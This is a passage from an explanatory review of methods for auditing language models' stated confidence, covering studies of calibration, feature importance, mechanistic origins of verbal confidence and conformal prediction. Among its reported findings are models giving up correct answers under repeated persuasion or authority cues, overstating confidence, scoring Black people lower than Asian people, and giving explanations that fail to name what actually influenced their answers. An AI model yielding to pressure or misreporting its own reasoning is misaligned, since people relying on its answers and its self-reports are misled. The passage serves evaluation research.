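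GPT-4o mini had a calibration error of 0.24 with token probabilities and 0.05 with stated numbers. The stated numbers were slightly worse at ranking people by income, with an AUROC of 0.83 compared with 0.85. Cruz and colleagues suggest this is because the models used only a few different numbers, which created many ties. Stated numbers improved calibration for most of the instruction-tuned models, but Yi 34B's error rose from 0.19 to 0.22.

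Cruz and colleagues then shuffled each field across the records and measured how much the AUROC fell. Occupation was considerably more important for the Llama 3 models than for XGBoost, a conventional model trained on the census data. XGBoost relied more on age and working hours. A language model can use what it learned in training about a named occupation, whereas XGBoost receives only a numerical code. Race had the lowest average importance of the ten fields.

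Yet some models' scores differed by race. Among people with the same true probability of a high income, the instruction-tuned Mixtral 8x22B scored Black people 0.17 lower on average than Asian people, and Yi 34B scored them 0.13 lower. Most of the other models had smaller gaps, and some models without instruction tuning had gaps in the opposite direction.

Race can have low importance even when the gap between groups is 0.17, for two reasons. The gap may come from other fields that differ between groups, such as occupation or place of birth. Cruz and colleagues also attribute part of it to instruction tuning, which pushes scores towards 0 and 1. High earners' scores end up too high, which favours groups with more high earners.

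The importance score can also miss changes in confidence, because AUROC depends only on the order of the model's stated probabilities. If a field made a model replace every 0.6 with 0.9 and every 0.4 with 0.1, the order would stay the same and the field's importance would be zero, although the model would be far more confident. A low importance score for the race field therefore doesn't show that the field has no effect on confidence. A direct test would change only that field in each record and measure how much the stated probability changes.

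Cruz and colleagues also tested how the scores respond to missing evidence. They gave two versions of Mixtral 8x7B, with and without instruction tuning, only place of birth and race at first, then added the other fields two at a time. Both versions were less confident with fewer fields, as they should be, but the standard deviation of the scores was between 0.16 and 0.41 for the instruction-tuned version and between 0.02 and 0.06 for the other. The same change in evidence can therefore change confidence by very different amounts before and after instruction tuning, even when both versions were pretrained on the same data.

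### Persuasion over several turns

Real users can keep arguing beyond a single sentence like the senior doctor's. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tried to talk six language models out of correct yes-or-no answers over four turns of conversation. They used 1,236 questions on general facts, medicine and hate speech. In some conversations, they added a note presenting the speaker as an authority. After each turn, they used a separate prompt to get a yes or no. They defined robustness as the percentage of questions on which persuasion did not turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

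The note about authority affected the models in opposite directions. On the factual questions, it lowered Llama 3.3 70B's robustness from 45.3% to 31.6% but raised Mistral 7B's from 8.9% to 27.4%. An evaluator who expects authority to be persuasive should still use a two-sided test and should not pool results across models.

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment, this time asking the models to state a confidence from 0 to 5 with each answer. Average robustness fell in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and question set, although the researchers had expected the request to make the models more resistant, as it seems to do in people. With the authority note, GPT-4o mini's robustness on factual questions fell by 42.3 percentage points. Mistral 7B became more robust on the medical questions. Asking for a stated confidence can therefore change how strongly a cue affects the answer.

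Zhang and colleagues found no such problem in ordinary classification tasks, where asking for a confidence left accuracy unchanged, though it slightly shifted the internal probabilities of models without instruction tuning. The risk may therefore be greater when someone presses the model to change its mind. If a product does not normally ask for a confidence, the evaluator should run some cases without the question and check that the cue affects the answers in the same way.

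Among the answers that eventually changed, average stated confidence began at 4.2 out of 5 and fell with each turn until the change. Confidence stayed high for answers that never changed. A cue may weaken a model's confidence well before it changes an answer, and a count of changed answers would miss this effect. It is unclear how much of the decline was due to persuasion, because repeating a question might also lower stated confidence and no condition used a neutral conversation of the same length.

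### What each study measured

| Study | What changed in the input | What the researchers measured | Comparison for "no effect" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda and colleagues | Batches of added details | Absolute change in average risk score | None |
| Xia and colleagues | Wording of the prompt | Standard deviation of stated confidence | Not needed, since every change was meant to be neutral |
| Cruz and colleagues | Shuffled census fields | Fall in AUROC | Score before shuffling |
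| Huang and colleagues | Persuasive messages | Changed answers, average stated confidence per turn | No neutral conversation |
| Zhang and colleagues | Approving, critical or irrelevant remarks | Average stated confidence | Irrelevant remarks |
| *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* | Corrected or paraphrased text | Accuracy and average predictive entropy | Original text |

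Only the study of native languages measured the entropy of a language model's predictions after changes to the input. It averaged the entropy over all the texts, so the difference in average entropy between two versions of the texts would correspond to the difference between two points of an Entropy-PDP. *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* also measured entropy, but changed the model's internal activity rather than the prompt. Zhang and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues in their confidence data, measured average shifts in stated confidence.

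None of these studies computed Entropy-PFI for a language model, and none tested GPT-6 or Gemini 4. Their numbers are therefore useful for planning an audit of a current model, such as for guessing how much a change of wording might matter, but not for predicting the audit's result.

Cruz and colleagues shuffled real census fields, which naturally depend on one another, and obtained a probability for each of two answers. The same model outputs could give an Entropy-PFI score for all ten fields if the average rise in entropy replaced the fall in AUROC. The scores would be hard to interpret for the instruction-tuned models, whose probabilities are often close to 0 or 1 whatever the evidence. As in the clinic example, a field can score near zero even though a model relies on it, because the model stays certain after the shuffle.

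## What a stated confidence reports

Inserting or shuffling a feature shows whether it changes a model's stated confidence, but the reason for the change is harder to establish. If a line about a senior doctor raises stated confidence from 0.60 to 0.95, the model may now rate its answer as more likely to be right, or it may only have become more likely to stand by it. A hospital that acts automatically on answers with a stated confidence above 0.90 needs that number to reflect the chance of being right. Experiments from 2026 suggest that stated confidence partly reflects both the chance of being right and the model's readiness to stand by its answer.

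### When a model forms its confidence

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a model works out its confidence while answering or later, when someone asks for it. They mainly used Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, on trivia questions. Each prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break, instructions for rating confidence, and a final colon, after which the model gave its rating. A language model processes text from left to right, so its internal activity at the line break cannot depend on the instructions that follow, and any confidence signal there must have formed before the request.

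The researchers altered the model's internal activity at one position at a time, or blocked the flow of information from one position to another, and recorded how the rating changed.

| Intervention | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|
| Push the line break's activity towards that of high- or low-confidence cases | Rose or fell accordingly, whereas the same push one token later had no effect |
| Scramble the answer's tokens, then restore only the line break's activity | Fell to the lowest class, then partly recovered |
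| Copy the line break's activity from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one | Fell, although the question and answer stayed the same |
| Stop the final colon from reading the question and answer | Changed in about 10% of cases, the same as in a control |
| Stop the final colon from reading the line break | Changed in about 21% of cases |
| Stop the line break from reading the answer | Changed in about 20% of cases |

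Effects at the line break also appeared in earlier layers than effects at the colon. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model assesses its answer while producing it, stores the result just after the answer, and retrieves that result when asked for its confidence. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activity at the line break explained 38%, so the stored signal contains information beyond the probability of the answer's words. Qwen 2.5 7B and the reasoning model Magistral Small gave broadly similar results. The effects were partial, and the researchers describe storage as the main route to a stated confidence but not the only one.

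The position of a cue therefore matters in an audit. A line placed before the answer can influence the stored assessment, whereas a line placed after it can only influence how the model turns that assessment into a number. An evaluator can keep the answer's text fixed and try the doctor's line in both places. If the line changes the stated confidence only when it comes before the answer, its effect probably passes through the stored assessment. The result is harder to interpret if the model reasons before giving its rating, because it can reassess the answer then.

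### Commitment and correctness

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether confidence affects what models do. Four models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then answered them again with an option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, although every question had a correct option. In Gemma 3 27B, the researchers pushed internal activity towards low or high confidence as the model answered. It abstained 66.5% of the time with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time with the strongest push towards high confidence.

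The direction of that push came from token probabilities, so the experiment doesn't show that stated confidence drives behaviour. The evidence for stated confidence is a correlation. In all four models, stated confidence helped predict abstention even after accounting for token probabilities, although it was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. The two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4.

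Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, followed this up with eight models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model answered a question and stated its confidence before the researcher mentioned abstaining. Later it saw its answer again and either committed to it or replaced it with "I don't know". Kumaran calculated the AUROC of the earlier confidence for predicting this choice and subtracted its AUROC for predicting correctness. Over 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, the difference averaged +0.16. For token probabilities in the models that did not reason first, the same difference averaged +0.015, indistinguishable from zero.

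The AUROC for commitment can be higher than the AUROC for correctness even when stated confidence is only an estimate of correctness. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model states 0.6 for half of its answers and 0.8 for the other half, and commits only to the answers at 0.8. Its confidence predicts commitment with an AUROC of 1. The AUROC for correctness is 0.38 lower, at 0.62, because 60% of the answers at 0.6 are right and 20% of those at 0.8 are wrong.

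Kumaran recognised this problem and ran a stricter test on the models that did not reason first, removing the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. If stated confidence were just a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder should predict nothing. Across eight combinations of model and question set, the remainder predicted abstention with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, no better than guessing. This is the best evidence that stated confidence includes some willingness to commit to an answer that is unrelated to whether the answer is right.

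The test assumes that token probabilities capture most of the model's information about whether its answer is correct. This assumption is less plausible for reasoning models, where uncertainty is spread over the whole chain of reasoning. In four of seven comparisons on such models, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than token probabilities did.

Kumaran also trained two simple classifiers on Gemma 4 31B's internal activity just after each answer. One predicted whether the model would later commit, with an AUROC of 0.94, and the other predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC of only 0.66. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since commitment is the model's own output and correctness depends on facts it may lack. A more informative result is that the two classifiers relied on almost unrelated patterns of activity. Kumaran then isolated the part of the stated-confidence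 pattern that token probabilities did not share. Shifting the model's activity along this part changed how often the model abstained.

### Components that inflate confidence

*Wired for Overconfidence*, the study of internal scores for high and low confidence numbers, also traces the source of inflated confidence in two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The researchers took questions that a model had answered wrongly and replaced its answer in the conversation with the right one. For the cases where this made the model favour high numbers much less, they searched for the connections inside the network that accounted for the difference. Fewer than 0.6% of all connections accounted for most of it, and cutting them removed 74–79% of the preference for high numbers. The components were largely the same for different sets of questions.

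*Wired for Overconfidence* reports that these components respond to the answer the model has given, largely regardless of whether it is right. The choice of cases probably contributed to this finding, because the researchers searched only where the true answer received less confidence than the model's own wrong one and were therefore likely to find components favouring the model's answers. Further control tests with substituted answers support their interpretation, but only for small models.

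Adjusting the ten most important components lowered the expected calibration error on one question set from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama, so the components affect the stated confidence on ordinary questions too. The stated confidence may not have become more informative, though, because lowering it on every question would also reduce an overconfident model's calibration error.

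If larger models have similar components, a cue could raise stated confidence without making the model less uncertain by other measures. Zhang and colleagues observed something like this when they compared 30 models. The opening remarks that raised stated confidence also weakened its correlation with the probability of the chosen option. That correlation was already weak, averaging 0.135 across individual questions. It was 0.48 when they compared averages for each combination of task, model and prompt, so an evaluator who sees only those averages would overestimate how closely the two measures agree on a single question.

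Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a lossy channel because many different internal states can produce the same number. Instructing the model to report its internal probabilities did not significantly improve the match between those probabilities and its stated confidence.

### What the two readings predict

Stated confidence may be the model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right (the self-evaluation reading) or a measure of how ready the model is to stand by that answer (the commitment reading). The two readings often predict the same response to a change in the input.

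| Change, with the answer held fixed | Self-evaluation | Willingness to commit |
|---|---|---|
| Add a test result that supports the answer | Confidence rises | Confidence rises |
| Add the senior doctor's agreement | Rises if the line misleads the assessment | Rises if the line makes the model readier to answer |
| Warn that a wrong answer would be very costly | No change | Falls, and the model abstains more |
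| Say that the user wants a decisive reply | No change | Rises, and the model abstains less |

The doctor's line can't distinguish between the two readings, since it could mislead a self-evaluation just as easily as it could encourage commitment. The warning about the consequences of an error is more useful because those consequences have no bearing on whether a given answer is right. The evaluator has to keep the answer fixed, because the warning might otherwise lead the model to answer more carefully, which would justify more confidence. Kumaran varied a cautionary instruction only in the later question about abstaining, after the model had stated its confidence, so those experiments do not show how a warning affects the stated number.

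*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that models tended to keep an initial choice even when another model advised against it, and changed their minds less often when their initial confidence was higher. Both readings predict this link between confidence and persistence, so it does not show which one is correct either.

Both readings can also be partly true, and Kumaran's results favour such a mixture. The mixture makes calibration measured in one setting less likely to hold in another. A hospital might find that 90% of its model's answers at 90% confidence are right, then add an instruction to be decisive. If the instruction raises confidence without improving the answers, the earlier check no longer applies.

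### When almost every answer gets the top value

Stated confidence can be audited this way only if it varies between inputs. If a model states 100% confidence for every input, every feature has an importance of zero, including the features that determine its answers.

In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) tested seven models on 524 trivia questions and asked for a confidence from 0 to 100. On average, the models stated 95% or more in 91.7% of their readable replies, although they answered 59–76% of the questions correctly. Two models never stated a confidence below 50%. Cacioli always took the most likely next token and used one short prompt, so the result describes the models under those conditions. It does not show that they lack information about their own errors.

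The ceiling especially hides rises in confidence. Suppose 92% of a model's answers already have a stated confidence of 100%, and a cue would otherwise raise confidence by ten points. The measured average rise is at most 0.8 points, well below the two-point shift that the evaluator in the earlier example wanted to detect. A cue that lowers confidence may also go unnoticed if the internal signal has to fall a long way before stated confidence drops below 100%.

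Large models vary widely in this respect. *EarthRecord* (2026), a study of AI agents that interpret satellite images, recorded a confidence with each answer.

| Model | Share of answers at 0.9 or above | Average when right | Average when wrong | AUROC for correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.1% | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 45.4% | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9% | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.79 |

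A shift of the same size could therefore mean different things in different models. Opus 5.5 and Astra separated right from wrong answers about equally well, but Opus 5.5's stated confidence had far more room to rise. The task may also matter. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which tests agents on question answering, GPT-5.6-sol placed almost all its answers between 90 and 100, while Claude Fable 5 used more of the scale.

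Even models that avoid the ceiling use few distinct confidence values. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, used only 15 to 28 of the 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100, mostly round ones. Their confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, so coarse numbers can be useful in an audit with many cases, though rounding may hide a small effect in a single case.

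Cacioli recommends screening a model before an audit and rejecting its stated confidence if it takes fewer than three distinct values, or if more than 95% of the values fall on the same side of 50%. The second rule suits small models on hard trivia, but it could wrongly reject an accurate model whose stated confidence varies sensibly between 60% and 99%. An evaluator of a strong model should therefore also check the share of answers at the most common value and how the stated confidence responds to planted evidence.

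Changing the rating format may reduce overconfidence. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 80% of cases when it gave a number, 27% when it could abstain, and 14% when it used words. But a new format can also disrupt the task. When Cacioli replaced the numbers with ten verbal classes, accuracy fell below 5% in five of the seven models. The evaluator should therefore recheck accuracy after changing the format.

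With an open-weight model, an evaluator can examine token probabilities and internal activity even when stated confidence is almost always near the top of the scale. In Cacioli's *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), Gemma 3 4B gave its top confidence values in 97.7% of replies, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554. The entropy of its first answer token had an AUROC of 0.701, and a classifier trained on its internal activity reached 0.837. In an exploratory experiment, fine-tuning the model on how often its repeated answers were right reduced the share of top values to 49.8% and raised the AUROC of its stated confidence to 0.774. However, the fine-tuned model stated almost only 5% or 95% and answered fewer trivia questions correctly, and an audit of it would not describe the original model.

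### Attributing confidence and answer entropy to the same features

An evaluator can learn more about a model's stated confidence by also attributing the entropy of its answers to the same features. For each version of each case, the evaluator collects several replies, averages their stated confidence, and computes entropy from their final answers.

In a constructed example, inserting four features into a medical prompt has the following average effects.

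| Inserted feature | Change in stated confidence | Change in answer entropy (nats) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive blood test | +0.15 | −0.30 | Answers became more consistent and confidence rose |
| Senior doctor agrees | +0.20 | −0.02 | Confidence rose with almost no gain in consistency |
| Scan that contradicts the history | 0.00 | +0.25 | Answers became less consistent but confidence stayed the same |
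| Request for a short reply | +0.05 | +0.10 | Answers became less consistent and confidence rose |

The doctor's line ranks first for stated confidence and last for answer entropy when inputs are ranked by the size of the average change. An evaluator should examine this line closely because it changes the stated confidence far more than it changes the answers. The contradictory scan made the model's answers unstable, but a doctor who relied on the stated confidence would see no sign of this.

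Differences in noise can also make the confidence and entropy rankings diverge. Answer entropy estimated from ten replies is imprecise, so two entropy rankings of the same features may disagree. To measure this, the evaluator can split each prompt's replies into two halves and rank the features by entropy in each half. A disagreement between the confidence and entropy rankings is evidence of a real difference only if it is clearly larger than the disagreement between the halves.

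Answer entropy also has a floor. If a model gives the same answer every time with and without the doctor's line, its entropy is zero in both cases, so there is no change in entropy to compare with the line's effect on stated confidence. The entropy ranking is not necessarily correct either, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

A further run in which the model can abstain gives a third ranking, which helps distinguish the two readings. If the features that affect stated confidence also affect how often the model abstains, but have little effect on accuracy or answer entropy, then stated confidence probably reflects a disposition to answer. This evidence is only suggestive, because a mistaken self-evaluation could produce the same pattern.

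### The model's own account

Asking the model what changed its confidence would take much less computation, but tests of whether models can identify what influenced their *answers* have had discouraging results.

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven frontier models questions along with a user's suggested answer. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when the suggestion was included, but at most once in four attempts when it was left out. Each model had to end its reply with a line naming the information it relied on, or "none". Nine of the eleven models named the suggestion in only 1–31% of the cases where it was influential.

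GPT-5 mini named the suggestion in 71% of cases where it had made a difference, but also in 65% of cases where it had not. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 55% and 23%. Zhou and colleagues scored the models on balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on influential and non-influential suggestions. A model that always or never names the suggestion scores 0.50. The eleven models scored between 0.50 and 0.66.

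Zhou and colleagues improved this by fine-tuning four open-weight models on the measured effects of removing the information, which raised their balanced accuracy to between 0.85 and 0.90. Training one model to acknowledge influences in its reasoning helped less. It scored 0.74 in its reasoning but still 0.50 in the final answer that users see.

Models' predictions about their own behaviour can be just as unreliable. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) describes a maths problem in which a short misleading note changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. Both models predicted that the note would not change their answer. In another example, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% probability that its code would use one of a list of built-in functions, but only one of five samples did.

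In one task in Zeng and colleagues' benchmark, the model has to identify which part of a prompt would affect the output most if removed, which is close to what an auditor wants to know. In another, it has to recall how confident it was. The benchmark compares each score with the score of a simple rule that ignores the individual case, such as always predicting the most common outcome. This comparison is important in an audit because a model that always names the lab results could score well just because lab results usually matter.

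A self-critical explanation does not show that a model is reliable. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) had six frontier models guess which text a teenager wrote, then explain their errors after seeing the correct answer. DeepSeek V4's explanations were the most self-critical, with some form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of 114, but it also had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence.

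Other work is more favourable to self-explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that explanations from 18 models helped other models predict how the explaining model would behave. Among the frontier models, the explanations helped more when the model stated high confidence, although that confidence did not predict whether the answer was right. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models for an edit to the input that would change their own prediction, and larger models succeeded much more often. But finding an edit that works is easier than identifying what caused the original output, since many edits may change it.

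None of these tests measured whether a model can identify what affected its stated confidence. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares the concepts in a question that most affect a model's answers with the concepts that the model's explanations mention. An evaluator could adapt this method by measuring each feature's effect on stated confidence instead, then comparing that effect with how often the model's explanations mention the feature.

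Making this comparison over many cases also takes far fewer replies than checking each explanation separately. If stated confidence varies between repeats with a standard deviation of 0.05, measuring one feature's effect in one case with a standard error of 0.01 takes 50 replies with the feature and 50 without it. Until a model passes such a test, its explanations of its confidence are useful at best for choosing which features to test.

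### Which steps need internal access

| Step | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Check for a ceiling, move a cue before or after the answer, add a cost warning, offer abstention | Text replies |
| Attribute stated confidence and answer entropy to the same features | Text replies, with repeats |
| Compare the model's explanations with measured effects | Text replies |
| Remove the part of stated confidence that token probabilities predict | Token probabilities for the answer |
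| Train classifiers on internal activity, alter it, block attention or trace components | The model's weights |

GPT-6 Astra does not return token probabilities, so an outside evaluator can run everything in the first three rows but not Kumaran's stricter test. Answer entropy might replace those probabilities, but Kumaran leaves open whether measures that cover the whole response track correctness in the same way for reasoning models.

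## Testing whether a driver of confidence is justified

A large effect on confidence can be justified. A model that becomes much more certain after reading a biopsy report is probably working as it should. Predictive entropy does not depend on the correct answer, so it cannot distinguish this effect from that of a senior doctor's agreement. To test whether a feature's influence is justified, an evaluator also has to measure the model's accuracy with and without the feature.

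### Comparing the effects on confidence and accuracy

The evaluator runs each labelled question in two versions, with the feature and without it, and records the stated confidence and whether the answer is right. With $\bar c_1$ and $\bar a_1$ for average confidence and accuracy with the feature, and $\bar c_0$ and $\bar a_0$ for the same averages without it, the feature's excess confidence is

$$\text{Excess} = (\bar c_1 - \bar c_0) - (\bar a_1 - \bar a_0)$$

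In a constructed example, the evaluator tests a relevant passage from a medical textbook and a line claiming an authority's support. For simplicity, every answer to the same version of the prompt has the same stated confidence.

| | Relevant passage | Authority cue |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, without and with | 0.65, 0.90 | 0.70, 0.88 |
| Accuracy, without and with | 0.64, 0.89 | 0.68, 0.70 |
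| Fall in entropy (nats) | 0.322 | 0.244 |
| Effect on confidence | +0.25 | +0.18 |
| Effect on accuracy | +0.25 | +0.02 |
| Excess confidence | 0 | +0.16 |

The passage ranks first by its effect on entropy, but the cue makes the model overconfident. With the cue, the model states 88% confidence but is right only 70% of the time.

The negative log-likelihood gives a similar test in nats. For a calibrated model, its average equals the average entropy, so the two should move together when a feature changes the model's confidence for good reason. If the outcomes are "right" and "wrong", the passage lowers the negative log-likelihood by 0.307 nats, close to the fall in entropy. The cue lowers entropy by 0.244 nats but raises the negative log-likelihood by 0.098, which means it makes the model more certain and its probabilities worse.

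Excess confidence takes more cases to measure than a shift in confidence, because each answer is either right or wrong. Suppose the cue turns 6% of answers from wrong to right and 4% from right to wrong. The change in correctness then has a standard deviation of 0.316, compared with 0.15 for the change in confidence in the earlier sample-size example. If the two changes are uncorrelated, detecting an excess of 0.02 takes about 2,390 cases, compared with 442 for a confidence shift of the same size, while detecting an excess of 0.16 takes about 40.

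Keeping only the cases where the answer stays the same would make a justified rise in confidence look excessive. Accuracy cannot change in those cases, so any rise in confidence would count as excess. But the passage may confirm some answers and correct others. The answers it leaves unchanged are right more often than the original answers were as a whole, which is a good reason for more confidence in them.

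The evaluator should also report all four averages, because an unjustified cue can improve calibration. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time but states 60% confidence, and a cue raises its stated confidence to 80% without changing any answers. The cue closes the gap between confidence and accuracy, yet it has an excess of 0.20. The same cue would probably also raise the model's confidence on questions where it was already overconfident.

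### Evidence that the model ignores

A model can also fail by leaving its confidence unchanged when its accuracy changes. Suppose half of a hospital's records include a lab report. The model is right 90% of the time with the report and 70% without it, but it always states 80% confidence. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so its expected calibration error is zero. Every attribution of its stated confidence, or of an entropy computed from that confidence, is also zero.

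Excess confidence is −0.20 here because accuracy changes but confidence does not. A hospital that accepts answers at 75% confidence or above, for example, would accept the whole set, including the half that is only 70% right. Raising the threshold to 85% would make it reject everything, including the half that is 90% right. Stated confidence of 90% for the more accurate half and 70% for the other would lower the average negative log-likelihood from 0.500 to 0.468 nats.

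Wood and colleagues mention the limiting case of a model whose uncertainty is the same for every input. Entropy-PFI is then zero for every feature, and Likelihood-PFI reduces to ordinary permutation importance. Likelihood-PFI could still show that the model's answers depend on the lab report, but not that its confidence should depend on it too. In a more realistic model, stated confidence might vary with the difficulty of the question and still ignore the lab report, so checking only that confidence varies would not find the fault.

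### When the correct answer survives an edit

Measuring accuracy on an edited prompt requires a label that is still correct after the edit.

| Edit | Is the original label still valid? |
|---|---|
| Insert or remove a cue | Yes, because a cue does not affect the correct answer |
| Add or withhold true information about the case | Yes, because the case itself is the same |
| Replace a fact with a different one | Not in general, because the prompt now describes another case |
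| Introduce a recording error | Yes, because the error changes the record and not the patient |

Suppose a question asks for the dose of a drug for a child weighing 12 kg, at 15 mg per kilogram, so the answer is 180 mg. If the evaluator changes the weight to 20 kg, the answer becomes 300 mg. A model that gets 90% of such questions right and states 90% confidence both before and after the change is perfectly calibrated, but scoring its new answers against the old labels would put its accuracy near zero and the excess of confidence over accuracy near 0.90.

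An evaluator who changes a fact in a patient's record can calculate a new label for a dose, but a new diagnosis would require specialists to judge a hypothetical patient, and they might disagree. Withholding the fact is usually easier because the patient's disease is unchanged and the original label still holds, although the missing information may itself affect the model.

The last two rows of the table can involve the same edit. If a potassium result changes from 6.9 to 4.1, the prompt may describe a different patient or the same patient with a typing error. If it is a typing error, the old label is still valid, but a model that relies on the wrong number has not necessarily made a mistake, because the record may contain no sign of the error. The evaluator therefore has to decide what the edit represents before scoring the answers.

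Likelihood-PFI measures how much the negative log-likelihood of the true outcome rises after a shuffle. By design, it keeps each case's original label. Suppose a calibrated model gives disease a probability of 0.95 after a positive scan and 0.05 after a negative one. For a patient whose scan result is reversed by the shuffle, the expected negative log-likelihood rises from 0.199 to 2.849 nats. This rise shows that the model relies on the real link between scans and disease, as it should. For real patients with the new scan result, the expected negative log-likelihood is still 0.199, so the rise doesn't measure how badly the model predicts for them.

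A randomly assigned cue has an expected Likelihood-PFI of zero, so the evaluator should instead compare the negative log-likelihood when every prompt includes the cue to the negative log-likelihood when none do, as in the first example.

### Calibration within groups

The excess-confidence test can also miss faults because it averages over questions. Suppose the textbook passage answers half of the questions and is irrelevant to the rest. It raises accuracy by 0.50 on the first half and not at all on the second, but it raises confidence by 0.25 on every question. The average excess is zero, even though the model is now underconfident on the questions the passage answers and overconfident on the others.

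The general remedy is to require calibration within many groups at once. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues call this multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), which proposes it as a protection against discrimination in predictions such as loan repayment or a cancer diagnosis. In essence, for every set $S$ in a chosen collection and every confidence $p$,

$$\big|\,P(\text{right} \mid \hat P = p,\; x \in S) - p\,\big| \le \alpha$$

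where $\alpha$ is the permitted error. Ordinary calibration uses a single set that contains every input. In an audit, the collection can include prompts with the authority cue, prompts without it, records with a lab report and records without one. The model that always states 80% fails on both of the last two sets. Demographic groups belong in the collection as well, given the racial gaps in some models' scores in the census study.

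Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a predictor meeting this standard can be built. For any collection of large sets, there is a multicalibrated predictor only slightly more complex than the description of the sets. The proof gives no reason to expect that a language model's stated confidence is already multicalibrated.

The choice of sets matters because a cue can do harm without causing miscalibration in the obvious ones. Suppose a model answers equal numbers of easy and hard questions. It states 0.90 on the easy ones and 0.50 on the hard ones, and is right 90% and 50% of the time. When a cue is present, it gives the same answers but states 0.70 on all of them. It is calibrated both with and without the cue, and the cue's excess is zero. But with the cue, its confidence no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC falls from 0.74 to 0.50, and the average negative log-likelihood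 rises from 0.509 to 0.611 nats. Adding the easy questions and the hard questions to the collection as separate sets would expose the problem.

The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of features. Ten features that are each present or absent define 20 sets, and their pairwise combinations define another 180. With five confidence bins per set, the evaluator makes 1,000 comparisons and can expect about 50 false findings at the 5% level. A bin with 100 answers and an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of four percentage points. Naming a few important sets before the test is better than searching through all of them afterwards.

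Calibration also depends on the population of inputs, which shuffling changes. The model that states 0.95 when the notes from two colleagues agree and 0.60 when they differ might be right 95% of the time in the first case and 40% in the second. Its average overconfidence would then be 0.02 on the hospital's records, where the notes agree in 90% of cases, and 0.10 after a shuffle that reduces agreement to 50%, although the model is the same. The 40% might also change, because doctors disagree mostly about hard cases and a shuffle spreads their disagreement over easy ones too. The evaluator should therefore measure calibration on the original records and use edited prompts only to compare versions of the same case.

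### Importance for conformal prediction intervals

Conformal prediction expresses uncertainty using true outcomes from the start. For a numerical prediction, the usual procedure sets aside some labelled cases, measures the model's absolute errors on them, and finds a distance $q$ that covers, say, 95% of those errors. With 999 cases, $q$ is the 950th smallest error. For a new case $x$, the model's prediction $f(x)$ becomes the interval from $f(x) - q$ to $f(x) + q$.

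This interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time if the new case and the labelled ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and colleagues (2025), in *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty*, also give an upper limit on this coverage, 95.1% with 999 cases and no tied errors. The guarantee is an average over all cases, so coverage can be below 95% in some groups.

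Mehdiyev, Majlatow and Fettke (2025) showed in *Integrating permutation feature importance with conformal prediction for robust Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that the effect of shuffling a feature depends on which data the evaluator shuffles. They trained a model with 18 features on 132,982 production steps at a German manufacturer of vessel components to predict how long each step would take. They used about 16,000 later steps to set the width of the prediction intervals and another 16,000 for testing, then shuffled each feature ten times.

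| Data in which they shuffled the feature | Width of the intervals | Share of true durations inside |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases | unchanged | fell for important features |
| Cases used to set the width | grew | rose |
| Both | grew | changed by little more than one percentage point at most |

Shuffling only the test cases made the predictions worse but left the width of the intervals unchanged, so the intervals missed more often. The model that always states 80% has the same fault. When both sets were shuffled, the larger errors in the first set widened the intervals to match the larger errors in the test set, so uncertainty rose about as much as the loss of information justified. In the test-only shuffle, the most important feature for coverage was the average duration of the same activity in the past, followed by the type of activity and the quantity produced.

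Mehdiyev and colleagues interpret the test-only shuffle as a simulation of noisy or mistaken entries in a live system. Under that interpretation, the labels are valid because a wrong quantity in the database does not change how long the work took. However, the results would not show how well the intervals cover real orders with the new quantity.

The choice of measure affected the ranking. When the measure was the width divided by the predicted duration, the assigned worker and the average total processing time ranked highest among the features of the production process. But the width was constant in the test-only shuffle, so only the predicted durations could have changed this ratio. An evaluator who used the ratio to measure uncertainty would be ranking features by their effect on the prediction.

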